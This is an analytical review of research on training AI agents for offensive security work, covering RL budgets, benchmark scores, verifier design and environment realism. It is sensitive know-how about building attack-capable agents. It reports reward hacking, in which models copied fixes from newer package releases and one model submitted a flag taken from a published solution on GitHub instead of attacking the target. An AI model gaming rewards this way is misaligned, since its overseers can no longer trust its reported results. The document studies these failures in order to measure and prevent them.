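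Security made up 4% of the task mix, against 68% for coding. If that is a share of the tasks in each step, the models made about 1,000 attempts at about 63 security tasks per step. Four percent of the budget would be $104,000 for Pro and $36,000 for Flash, but actual spending on security could be very different, because the average length of an attempt varies up to 90-fold between sources of tasks. All the security tasks involved reproducing vulnerabilities, drawn from the tens of thousands of confirmed bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a programme that automatically tests open-source software.

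During training, the team tested both models on MiMo Cyber Bench, its in-house security test. *MiMo-V2.6* plots the scores against training steps and describes a steady rise for both sizes, alongside similar rises in coding, office work and visual design. It fits no formula to the security curve, and it plots scores against cost only for DeepSWE, a coding test on which Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during RL and Flash from 48.7% to 65.7%. The published results therefore show that security scores rose with training, but not how much each additional dollar raised them or how close the models came to a ceiling.

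The final scores are more informative. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored highest among the closed models in Xiaomi's comparison on each of the last three tests.

| Test (score in %) | V2.6 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (vulnerability reproduction) | 94.0 | 95.1 | 40.0 | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (in-house) | 80.2 | 77.2 | 0.0 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro (reproduction of complex vulnerabilities) | 66.3 | 47.5 | 17.7 | 79.1 |
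| ExploitBench (stages of exploit development) | 47.9 | 25.3 | 16.6 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym (exploit development) | 17.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 30.3 |

Both model sizes, Flash and Pro, are close to saturating CyberGym, which tests the skill they were trained on, and Flash is slightly ahead. Pro is clearly better at exploit development, scoring almost twice as high as Flash on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. It is still well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on both, and further behind the newer GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

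Pro's odds of success are 0.8 times Flash's on CyberGym, 1.2 times on MiMo Cyber Bench, 2.2 times on SEC Bench Pro and 3.4 times on ExploitGym. The limited room for differences between scores near 100% therefore doesn't explain the contrast.

Both models seem to have mastered reproducing the kind of bug that OSS-Fuzz finds, but not vulnerability reproduction in general. SEC Bench Pro also tests reproduction, and Pro leads Flash on it by almost 19 points, which suggests that size matters for more than exploit development. Many of CyberGym's bugs come from OSS-Fuzz too, and *MiMo-V2.6* does not describe removing them from the training tasks. If some of them remained, part of the 94% reflects memory.

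The improvement in exploit development is still notable, because the models' security practice in RL consisted of reproducing bugs. If Xiaomi ran all 898 ExploitGym tasks, V2.5 Pro solved about 2 of them and V2.6 Pro about 160. Practice at triggering bugs may have helped the models exploit them, but so may their much more extensive coding practice.

The scores don't show how much of this is due to RL, because Xiaomi trained both models further by distillation after RL. In this stage, the model makes new attempts and specialised teacher models grade its output token by token. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Pro went from 72.6% after RL to 71.9% in its final form, while Flash went from 65.7% to 67.9%. Distillation therefore narrowed the gap between them by almost 3 points. It may also have helped Flash catch up on security tasks, but *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't report security scores from before and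 after distillation.

Comparing V2.6 with V2.5 is harder still, since Xiaomi changed much more than the amount of RL between the two versions. V2.5 Pro's score of zero on MiMo Cyber Bench is also suspicious. An untrained model with 9 billion parameters scored 5.7% on a smaller version of that test, so the zero may reflect a harness mismatch rather than a complete lack of skill. The team also corrected CyberGym's test environments, which it considered flawed, before using them, so its 94.0% isn't comparable with the 85.6% that GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached by June.

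### Separating the two stages of training

Two smaller experiments report scores after both SFT and RL, which shows how much RL added. Xiaomi's team also ran one of these. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on attempts recorded from MiMo, including 11 billion tokens on security. They then applied GRPO with about 1,000 vulnerability-reproduction tasks and none from other fields. They tested the model on the smaller version of MiMo Cyber Bench, which has the same distribution of tasks as the training set.

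The other experiment, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* by Normann, Happe and colleagues at TU Wien, studies privilege escalation on Linux. The agent starts with an ordinary user account and must gain root access, which means full administrative control of the machine. The verifier checks whether the agent has read a random secret from a file that only root can open. A program generated the practice machines from ten families of weaknesses. The team tested the model on 12 separate scenarios, with ten runs of each. Each run could last up to 60 rounds, where a round is one response from the model and the execution of its commands. The main results count only successes within the first 20 rounds.

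| Success rate | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, vulnerability reproduction | 5.7% | 31.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, Linux privilege escalation | 40.8% | 79.2% | 93.3% |

SFT contributed more percentage points than RL in both cases, 26 against 16 for the 9B model and 38 against 14 for the 4B model. Percentage points exaggerate the difference for the 4B model's task, privilege escalation, because little room remained after SFT. SFT multiplied the 4B model's odds of success by 5.5, and RL multiplied them again by 3.7. For the 9B model, the factors were 7.5 and 1.9. RL's share also depends on the order of the stages, since RL started from models that SFT had already improved.

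RL's 14-point gain in privilege escalation amounts to 17 more successful runs out of 120, and 11 of those came from just two scenarios, where the SFT model had often run out of rounds. The RL model succeeded in every run of 11 of the 12 scenarios. In the twelfth, a type of container escape that the team had deliberately left out of training, it succeeded in two of ten runs. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with no such training, solved that scenario every time. Normann and colleagues conclude that the skill transfers to new examples of familiar weaknesses, but consider it an open question whether it transfers to unfamiliar ones. With only one withheld scenario, the results can't support a much stronger conclusion.

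RL also made the agent faster. It succeeded within five rounds in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, although Claude succeeded in every run within 20 rounds. The two training stages together cost an estimated $121. For a narrow task with a cheap verifier, a developer can therefore get a large improvement for a tiny fraction of Xiaomi's budget.

However, more training did not always help. Normann and colleagues ran RL for 1,000 steps with each of four reward designs and tested the model every 100 steps on practice machines it had not seen in training. In all four cases, success on these unseen machines peaked between steps 200 and 400 and was lower at step 1,000, while success on the training machines stayed high. With a reward for success alone, success on the unseen machines fell from 88% to 83%. With an added bonus for finishing in few rounds, it fell from 90% to 75%,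 apparently because the model learned to try familiar exploits before it had any evidence for them. With a bonus for using little computing time instead, it fell only from 90% to 87%.

Each of these figures comes from 100 runs, and the peak is the best of ten measurements, so some of the decline is probably chance. The 15-point drop is too large to be explained by chance alone. A sigmoid always rises with compute, so it cannot describe such a run past its peak. Any scaling law for RL compute therefore assumes a supply of tasks varied enough to prevent overfitting, and nobody has measured how large that supply must be for security agents.

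### Training only the plan

Reinforcement learning on long security tasks is slow because it requires many long attempts. In *Mastermind*, GPT-5.5 took an average of 6.8 minutes per attempt to reproduce a vulnerability, and one pass through the 260 training tasks required 4,160 attempts. Du and colleagues trained only a planner, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which writes a strategy of at most 2,000 tokens covering where to look, what sort of input to construct and how to check the result. An existing agent, whose parameters stay fixed, then carries out the plan. Attempts take as long as before, but the training updates cover only the short plan rather than the millions of tokens the agent may process.

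The team trained the planner with SFT and then GRPO, using GPT-5.4 mini to carry out its plans. They tested the planner with GPT-5.4 mini and two other models on 200 further CyberGym tasks. Each task allowed up to eight attempts, with notes from each failed attempt available to the next.

| Model carrying out the plan | Notes but no separate planner | Notes and untrained planner | Notes and trained planner |
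|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |

Training raised the planner's results by 12 to 15 points over the untrained planner. The gain was nearly as large with the two models it had never worked with in training as with GPT-5.4 mini, so some of what it learned about investigating bugs applies to more than one agent. But the untrained planner did worse than no planner. Compared with using no planner, the trained planner raised results by 7.0 points with GPT-5.4 mini, 7.5 with GPT-5.5 and 4.0 with GLM 5.1. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement over the untrained planner to GRPO, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of GRPO from that of SFT.

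The gain also depends on how many attempts the test allows. On the first attempt, before there are any notes, GPT-5.4 mini solved 22.0% of the tasks alone and 35.0% with the trained planner, a gain of 13 points. Over eight attempts without notes, it solved 42.5% alone and 45.5% with the planner, a gain of 3 points, or six tasks. The trained planner seems to find a good plan sooner but to offer fewer alternatives when that plan fails. A scaling law fitted to one-attempt scores could therefore overstate how much RL helps anyone who can try repeatedly.

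## How realistic the training environment is

Every recording and every RL attempt comes from some environment, and that environment's realism affects what the model can learn. Realism has no unit of measurement, but a developer can change most of its parts separately.

| Part of the environment | Less realistic | More realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A language model makes up each command's output | Commands run on a real machine |
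| Verifier | Any outcome that resembles success earns the reward | Only the intended result earns it |
| Tools and files | The source code of a single function | All the source code, the compiled program and a debugger |
| Variety | A few targets in a fixed configuration | Many targets in changing configurations |
| Reaction | Nothing changes unless the agent acts | A defender notices the agent and responds |

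An environment can be realistic in one respect and crude in another. CTF-Dojo runs real commands, for example, but its targets have no defender.

### Real and simulated execution

The AWS team's two studies offer the best available comparison of real and simulated environments, because the team built one of each. CTF-Dojo uses real containers, while in Cyber-Zero one language model acts as the player and another simulates the terminal.

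The simulated terminal's prompt contains the writeup and the flag, while the player's contains only the task. When the player keeps repeating a mistake, the terminal can add a short hint to its output. Zhuo and colleagues found that the player captured far fewer flags without these hints. The player is also instructed to present any hint as its own idea and to make some mistakes on purpose, so part of the trial and error in the recordings is staged.

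Using a language model to simulate the terminal limits what a student model can learn. If the terminal's hint stays in the recording, the student learns to act on a message that no real machine prints. If the developer deletes the hint, the student learns to imitate a change of plan with no visible cause. The terminal may also print the right flag for a faulty script, because the model simulating it already has the flag and can't reliably work out what a decryption program would print. The team kept only recordings that ended in the right flag and that another AI check found consistent with the writeup, but neither check can show that the commands would have worked.

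The two studies are otherwise quite similar. Both trained the same Qwen3 models with the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes, and tested them under the same harness on the same 323 tasks. But Cyber-Zero used almost twenty times as many recordings, which complicates the comparison.

| Student | CTF-Dojo: points gained per 100 recordings | Cyber-Zero: points gained per 100 recordings | Ratio |
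|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 0.10 | 11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.15 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.04 | 0.12 | 17 |

Zhuo and colleagues present CTF-Dojo as the more data-efficient method based on such figures. But the ratios are weak evidence about execution, since a small dataset nearly always shows a larger gain per recording. If both kinds of recording were equally useful for training and twenty times the data doubled the gain, the smaller dataset would still show ten times the gain per recording.

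Comparing datasets of similar size is more informative. The 14B student trained on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, with about 950 recordings of 460 challenges, solved 53 of the 91 InterCode-CTF tasks, two fewer than the untrained model. The 14B student trained with CTF-Dojo solved 65, using only 486 recordings of 274 challenges. On NYU CTF Bench, both methods brought the 14B student to 11 of 192 tasks, but Cyber-Zero needed roughly 3,000 recordings, one per challenge.

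Both comparisons suggest that a recording from a real machine is more useful for training, perhaps several times more, but neither isolates that effect. CTF-Dojo used a second teacher, though this explains little of the difference because it added less than a point to the 14B student's average. The challenges also came from different collections, and the teachers received different kinds of help. If the two InterCode-CTF results are treated as independent, the 13-point gap between them has a 95% interval from about −1 to 27.

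Running real software doesn't guarantee a working target either. CTF-Dojo's automatic check confirms that a container starts and that its services answer on the expected ports, and the team tested a tenth of the challenges by hand. Some of the 384 challenges that neither teacher model solved may therefore be broken rather than hard.

### Abstract simulators and active defenders

Researchers trained attack agents in simulation long before language models could use a terminal. Environments such as CyberBattleSim and CybORG represent a network as a set of abstract nodes. The agent picks from a fixed list of moves, such as scanning a node or exploiting a known weakness, and the simulator applies a rule to decide the result. Each attempt takes very little computing time, so an agent can make a huge number of them.

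Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and conclude that the resulting agents do not transfer to real infrastructure, because their moves are too abstract and the simulated networks have at most tens of nodes. This is a judgement about the design, as they give no transfer rates. CybORG has a simulated version and an emulated one, which runs real operating systems on virtual machines. In principle, researchers could measure transfer by training an agent in the fast simulation and testing it in the slower emulation.

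There is a plausible reason to doubt that skills learned in abstract simulations transfer to real machines. A move like "exploit node 3" leaves out nearly everything that makes the step difficult, including finding the right tool, writing the input and interpreting an error message. Somebody has to write software that turns each abstract move into commands, and that software, rather than the agent, then handles much of the difficulty.

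Agents based on language models avoid this problem because they type the same commands in a simulated terminal as in a real one. Cyber-Zero is evidence that skills learned in simulation can then transfer to real systems. Its Qwen3 students learned only from invented output, yet they solved 9 to 11 percentage points more tasks in real containers than before training. A simulator may therefore be useful even if its output is inaccurate, as long as the agent acts in it as it would on a real system.

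None of the training environments for language models described so far has an active defender, although researchers extended an older simulator, CyberBattleSim, so that attackers and defenders trained together. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the resulting defenders coped better with sophisticated attackers. An agent that trains without a defender is never penalised for being noisy or slow, and may learn habits that would work badly on a defended network. The effect could be large, since in tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues an attacking agent captured every flag on two networks of virtual machines when nobody defended them, and none when a defending agent used its best strategy. Nobody appears to have measured whether training against such a defender would help the attacker.

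### What the agent can see and use

The files in an environment determine which skills an agent can practise there. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge, for 138 functions with known vulnerabilities, whether each function's own code was enough to recognise the flaw. In 99 cases (71.7%) it wasn't, usually because the decisive evidence was in another function that the first one calls. An environment that shows the agent one function at a time therefore forces it to guess in most cases, even if the labels are accurate.

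CyberGym gives the agent a project's source code but not the compiled program. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's team added the program to its training environments because human researchers run a target under a debugger and adjust their input based on what they observe. Having the program lets the model practise this kind of experimenting, rather than mainly reading code.

A richer training environment can fail to help a model that hasn't yet learned to explore it. Li and colleagues trained a 7B model that could query a map of the program's code. When they applied RL without SFT first, the model made no queries throughout training, so RL had no attempts with queries to compare with the others. After SFT on a teacher's investigations, the model took an average of 16.6 turns per attempt.

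The harness is also part of the environment. Xiaomi's team worried that a model trained under one harness would learn habits that fail under another, so it trained under several. It built small harnesses for this, which are somewhat less realistic than commercial ones such as OpenAI's Codex but give a cleaner reward. Commercial harnesses contain many instructions that the reward doesn't measure, and a model may learn to ignore those during training.

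### When the verifier is wrong

CyberGym requires an input to crash the old version of a program but not the repaired one. This rule has two weaknesses. If the historical repair was incomplete, the verifier rejects a correct input that still crashes the repaired version. The two versions may also differ in ways unrelated to the bug. If one of those changes removed a different flaw, an input that triggers that flaw can pass.

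Xiaomi's team replaced this rule for its RL training with a verifier based on sanitizer reports. A sanitizer is a debugging tool that stops a program at a memory error and records what went wrong and where. The verifier accepts an input only if the crash matches the original report in both the type of error and the first of the project's own functions in the list of active functions. Because the check only compares text, it takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same report. The team rejected AI judges because their results on the same input varied from run to run.

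| What the agent's input does | Before-and-after test | Type-and-location test |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers the described bug, fully repaired | Accepts | Accepts |
| Triggers the described bug, incompletely repaired | Rejects | Accepts |
| Triggers another bug that other changes removed | Accepts | Rejects, unless type and location match |
| Triggers the described bug, but the crash occurs in a different function | Accepts | Rejects |

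The last row shows a drawback of the new rule. Damage to a program's memory can cause a crash far from the original mistake, so one bug can produce different reports. Xiaomi's team makes the rejection fair by telling the agent which type of error to cause and in which function. CyberGym's descriptions, which a language model wrote, are often much vaguer and sometimes wrong. The precise description makes the reward more accurate but the task less realistic, because someone hunting for an unknown bug has no such description. Xiaomi changed the verifier, the description and the available files together, so we can't tell from its high scores how much each change mattered.

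Accuracy matters most on hard tasks. Suppose that an agent truly succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and that the verifier wrongly accepts a share f of the failures but never rejects a success. The share of rewarded attempts that are actually failures is then

(1 − s) f / (s + (1 − s) f)

With f = 2%, this gives:

| True success rate | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded attempts that are failures | 66% | 28% | 7% | 2% |

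A verifier that is good enough for easy tasks can be useless for hard ones. GRPO makes this worse because it reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group, and on a hard task the verifier has often accepted that lone success by mistake. Developers who move to harder tasks as a model improves therefore also need a better verifier.

### A correct reward that checks too little

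Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can provide a poor reward. Li and colleagues trained their 7B model to decide whether a function is vulnerable. They tested it on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both correctly. Random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right.

They compared three rewards for the RL stage. The first depended only on the verdict. The second also gave credit for naming the type of weakness. The third, called VulAgentRL, added credit for citing the same places in the code that the teacher, Claude Opus 4.7, had cited as evidence.

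| Training | Pairs correct | Functions correct | Queries per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.4% | 54.5% | 7.6 |
| SFT, then RL on the verdict | 27.7% | 56.7% | 5.6 |
| SFT, then RL on verdict and type | 28.9% | 58.6% | 4.6 |
| SFT, then RL on verdict, type and evidence | 37.8% | 63.3% | 4.3 |

After RL on the verdict alone, the model did barely better than chance. It called both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward. Li and colleagues conclude that the verdict-only reward led the model to over-report vulnerabilities because guessing could earn reward.

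The verdict-only model over-reports less than those two figures suggest. Its accuracy and F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) imply that it called about 52% of all functions vulnerable, when the correct share is 50%. The model trained with the full reward called about 42% vulnerable, so it under-reports. The verdict-only model's main problem seems to be that it can't distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version, so it gives both the same label.

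The evidence reward brought the largest improvement, 8.9 points on pairs. But it also gave the model new information about where a much stronger model had looked, so some of the gain may come from extra teaching rather than a stricter check. A useful control would reward agreement with the teacher's evidence without changing the RL reward, for example during SFT.

### Reward hacking and unearned flags

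Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. RL then reinforces the shortcut, so the training score rises even if the model isn't getting better at the task.

Xiaomi's team saw this in early experiments, though its published examples come from code repair, not security. When asked to fix a bug in a software package, the model would install a newer release of the package and copy the fix. The tests passed, but the model had not worked out the repair. Vulnerability reproduction could leak answers in a similar way, because a project's later versions may include a test input for the repaired bug.

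Before RL, the team trained the model on examples in which it recognises such a shortcut and corrects itself. The team also removed leftover files and later versions from the coding environments and cut off network access. A dedicated "hack agent" then searched for remaining shortcuts. It found many that nobody had seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more, so the team repeated the process until the agent found none. Some shortcuts may still have remained, since the model in training may become better at finding them than the hack agent. The team therefore also audited attempts throughout training.

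When an AI grader confirms a hack, it sets that attempt's reward to zero. In a group of 16 attempts with one legitimate success, three hacks and 12 failures, the success and the hacks would each have an advantage of +0.75 without this correction. With it, the legitimate success has an advantage of +0.94 and each hack has −0.06, so training weakly discourages the hacks.

Reward hacking is harder to distinguish from skill in security training, because attackers look for routes that a system's designers overlooked. An agent that reaches the flag through an unintended bug has still broken in. ExploitGym's judge rejected almost a third of Mythos Preview's flags because the model found them this way, but many of those attempts may have shown real skill.

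*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* measures how often agents obtain flags without an attack, using 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 CTF challenges. Two AI judges labelled every step of each attempt and looked for the first genuine attack on the target, while a fixed procedure found where the flag first appeared in the record. Security researchers checked a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag was obtained without a demonstrated attack.

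Of the 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed an attack that the agent had carried out. In another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, and a human confirmed the derivation. The other 16.2% had neither. Most of these (151) were flags that the environment exposed directly, and 17 came from memory or outside sources. In one of those 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' solution on GitHub and submitted the flag printed there.

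A correct flag is poor evidence of how the agent got it, which matters for any training set that relies on flags alone. If CTF-Dojo's recordings had the same 16.2% share, about 79 of the 486 would teach a shortcut. The true number could be quite different because the teachers, harness and challenges were not the same. Developers can't easily filter such recordings out. A simple keyword test matched 28.2% of the genuine solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, no better than chance. Reliable filtering seems to require reading the whole attempt, which takes more work per recording. Nobody has yet trained one student on all successful recordings and another on only the genuine ones, so the harm from shortcuts is unknown.

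### More environments or more attempts

The clearest experiment on variety comes from computer use, where agents operate ordinary software through screenshots and clicks. It is not evidence about security tasks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, built imitations of 94 web applications and used them to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by SFT on successful recordings from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared three datasets:

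| Dataset | Environments | Recordings | Recordings per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Middle | 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| Broad | 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

Going from 10 environments to 80 with the same number of recordings improved performance modestly. Doubling the recordings to 6,000 on those 80 environments improved it substantially more. Wang and colleagues conclude that variety provides gains that more recordings alone can't. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't test 6,000 recordings from only 10 environments. That test would show whether additional recordings are useful only when the environments are varied, or whether they help as much without that variety, in which case variety would hardly matter at this scale.

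The team's RL results also suggest a limit to what models can learn from imitations. RL on its tasks raised the larger of its two models by 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, a test of mostly desktop software, but by only 2.0 points on WebArena, whose websites were not in the training set. The imitations leave out logins, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures. Those omissions might explain part of the gap, but so might other differences between the two tests.

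In security, the nearest evidence comes from CTF-Dojo, which randomised incidental details between attempts. DeepSeek solved 217 challenges within four attempts with randomisation and 156 without, a larger gain than Qwen3-Coder's. This measures how many recordings the teacher model produced, not what a student model learned from them. Some of the gain may also come from replacing broken configurations, since a language model wrote them and a new random one sometimes works where the old one didn't.

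Making training environments more varied leaves fewer resources for making them realistic. At an hour each, an expert would need 658 hours, or more than sixteen working weeks, to set up CTF-Dojo's challenges by hand, whereas the automatic method takes under six minutes. However, automating construction makes verification harder. Wang and colleagues found that when one AI agent builds an environment and also writes its verifier, the verifier tends to check the construction steps instead of the task. They therefore gave the two jobs to separate agents and hid the builder's scripts from the agent writing the verifier.

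The machine time needed to run a realistic environment can matter even more than the work of building it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 machine-hours for RL. An attempt at a simple puzzle takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, while an attempt on a realistic network takes two hours and succeeds 5% of the time. The developer has enough time for 6,000 puzzle attempts or 500 network attempts. If attempts are run in groups of 16 and a group is useful only when it contains both successes and failures, each useful group takes an average of 16 attempts on the puzzles and 29 on the network. The developer therefore gets 375 useful groups from the puzzles or 17 from the network. The model would have to learn about 22 times as much from each useful network group to make the network the better choice.

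The supply of tasks also affects what developers train models to do. Xiaomi chose vulnerability reproduction partly because OSS-Fuzz provides far more confirmed examples of it than are available for any other kind of security task. There is no comparable source of realistic networks, so a developer who needs thousands of varied environments will probably train models on narrower skills and hope that they transfer.

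### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the realism of the environment when training security agents, with compute held fixed. Li and colleagues come close for the reward, but their task is to detect vulnerabilities rather than exploit them, and their best reward contains extra information from the teacher. Comparing CTF-Dojo with Cyber-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of execution, because they also differ in their challenges, amount of data and help from the teacher.

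A cleaner experiment on the effect of real execution could start from the 150 CTF-Dojo challenges that have both a working container and a public writeup. The same teacher model would attempt each challenge in the container and in a simulated terminal, with the same hints. Researchers would keep only the challenges solved in both, with equal numbers of recordings of similar length from each environment. They would then train identical student models on 50, 100, 200 and 400 recordings from one environment or the other, and test them all on real machines. A comparison at only one training size couldn't show whether real execution raises the whole scaling curve, makes it steeper, or helps only when data is scarce.

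The researchers would need to run the RL comparison in two ways. One would give both environments the same total compute, including the time spent running commands, to show developers which environment is the better use of their compute. The other would give both the same number of attempts, to show how much an agent learns from each realistic attempt. The researchers could then add a check on how the agent reached the flag, and an active defender. Testing real and simulated execution with every combination of these additions, including neither, would take eight training runs, not counting repeats.

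The experiment would also need a larger test. Researchers would need about 3,300 independent results per student model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two students that solve about a quarter of the tasks. That is about ten times the 323 tasks in the AWS tests. Fewer results would be needed if both students were given the same tasks, but chance differences between training runs would increase the number.

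## How much of the gain comes from security training

Open models improve a great deal when their developers train them on security tasks. It is unclear whether the leading commercial models have improved for the same reason, because their developers have also made them better at programming, reasoning and long tasks of every kind. Those broad gains may be enough to improve security skill on their own, or a model may need practice on security tasks before it can use its general ability to carry out successful attacks.

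The two can be written as one formula. If p is a model's success rate on a security test, G its general ability and T the amount of its security training, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + bG + cT

where the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The general-ability explanation says that c is close to zero, and the security-training explanation says that it is large. New releases often raise G and T together, so comparing two of them can't separate b from c.

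If c is close to zero, forecasters can predict security scores from general benchmarks, and leaving security tasks out of training will barely slow the growth of offensive skill. If c is large, forecasts depend on what developers choose to train on, and developers rarely publish this in detail.

### What Anthropic says about its models

Anthropic has consistently attributed the gain to general ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not "explicitly" train the model for its exploit skills, and that these skills came from improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give defenders access to the model, also credits the model's coding and reasoning.

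Anthropic makes a stronger claim about two later models in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, saying that it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Its statement about Mythos Preview allows for some security problems among that model's coding exercises, while the one about the Opus models seems to rule out deliberate security training. The Opus models' training data still probably contains a lot about security, since it includes public web pages.

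Two trends fit Anthropic's account. Its index of general capability, which combines hundreds of benchmarks, also rose faster leading up to Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates the new rate at 1.86 to 4.3 times the old one, depending on the date chosen for the start of the faster growth, but few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely on the index. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* finds that the length of security tasks models can complete has grown at about the same pace as the length of software tasks. But the two rates would also match if developers had trained models on both kinds of task.

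### Two models without deliberate security training

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is the closest thing to an experiment, because Anthropic withheld security practice from both and Opus 5 has greater general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, the company's strongest security model at the time. The last column below gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

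| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: stages of exploit development reached | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

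In Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets an entry point into an up-to-date open-source program and must find an unknown bug, then exploit it as far as it can. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier model found.

Opus 5's results are the best public evidence that security skill can rise without deliberate security training. The odds of producing a working Firefox exploit rose elevenfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding bugs. AISI tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and judged it similar overall to the Mythos models. That version completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step corporate network range, in eight of ten attempts.

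Opus 5 is clearly behind Mythos 5 at turning bugs into exploits, even though Anthropic describes the two as comparable on many general tests, with Opus 5 sometimes ahead. Mythos 5 had seven times the odds of producing a working Firefox exploit. Something those general tests don't measure must explain the gap. It could be security training, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Mythos 5 had any, and a difference in model size could matter too. Opus 5 doesn't seem to be behind because it gives up early. On ExploitBench, prompts to keep trying raised it only from 9.6 to 10.1 of the 16 stages, while Mythos 5 reached 10.8 with the same prompts.

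The Firefox figures also rest on less evidence than 250 attempts suggest. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes on this test used the same two bugs. A model that learns to exploit one more bug can therefore gain dozens of successes at once.

### Predicting security scores from general ability

If the general-ability explanation is right, a method called observational scaling should work well on security tests. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, introduced it as a way to fit scaling laws without training any models. They took about 100 public models and reduced their benchmark scores to a few general factors, S₁ to S_K. A new task's success rate p is then a sigmoid in those factors:

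log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b₁S₁ + … + b_K S_K

Each factor grows with the logarithm of training compute. Model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a single curve can cover all of them. Researchers fit the curve's constants on weaker models, then use it to predict how stronger ones will perform. Ruan and colleagues found that results on simpler, non-agentic benchmarks precisely predicted how models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

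That study is older than Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitGym, so it doesn't cover them. Its formula also has no term for security training. A model with a lot of security training should therefore score above the curve, and the gap would be a useful estimate of how much the training added. Results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggest that such gaps would be large for exploit development and small for finding bugs.

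The factors may be less general than they look. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that the strongest factor in such analyses partly tracks the number of parameters, so the method can conflate a model's size with its skill. A rival method that separates the two predicted results better on most of the reasoning tasks tested. In security, confusing size with skill could lead a forecaster to overestimate a large model with little relevant training and underestimate a small specialist model.

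### Evidence for targeted training

Experiments that start from one model and add security practice avoid most of this confusion, because general ability changes much less than between releases. In these experiments c is well above zero, at least on tests close to the training tasks. The security training that turned Qwen 3.5 into OpenAegis raised its odds of success on CyberGym 3.3-fold. Xiaomi trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen to reproduce vulnerabilities, and its odds of success on Xiaomi's in-house test rose almost fifteenfold.

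In the openly speculative essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspects that the same thing happened at Anthropic, and that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious RL on cyberattacks, contrary to the company's account. Beren reasons that attacks are easy to verify, open-source targets are plentiful, and Anthropic already had the software for training coding agents. The gains were also huge in security, substantial in coding and smaller in most other areas. Beren would expect a broad advance in pretraining to have spread them more evenly.

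The uneven profile is weaker evidence than it seems. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym against 67% for Opus 4.6, a moderate gain, but its successes on ExploitGym rose from 15 to 157 of 898, or from 1.7% to 17.5%. Suppose that an exploit takes ten steps, each about as hard as a CyberGym task, and that every step must succeed. The expected success rates are then

0.67¹⁰ = 1.8% and 0.83¹⁰ = 15.5%

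Ten is just the number of steps that fits, and real exploits don't divide so neatly. Still, a moderate improvement in each step is enough to produce an overall jump this large, with or without special training.

Beren also predicted that open models could reach Mythos Preview's level within a year, given similar training. MiMo-V2.6 Pro reached that level on ExploitGym in about five months, scoring 17.8%, although the two models may have been tested with different time limits. This result doesn't decide between the explanations either, because Xiaomi spent far more of its training on coding than on security. The two kinds of training probably reinforce each other, since coding skill can supply the early successes that RL needs, as Beren notes.

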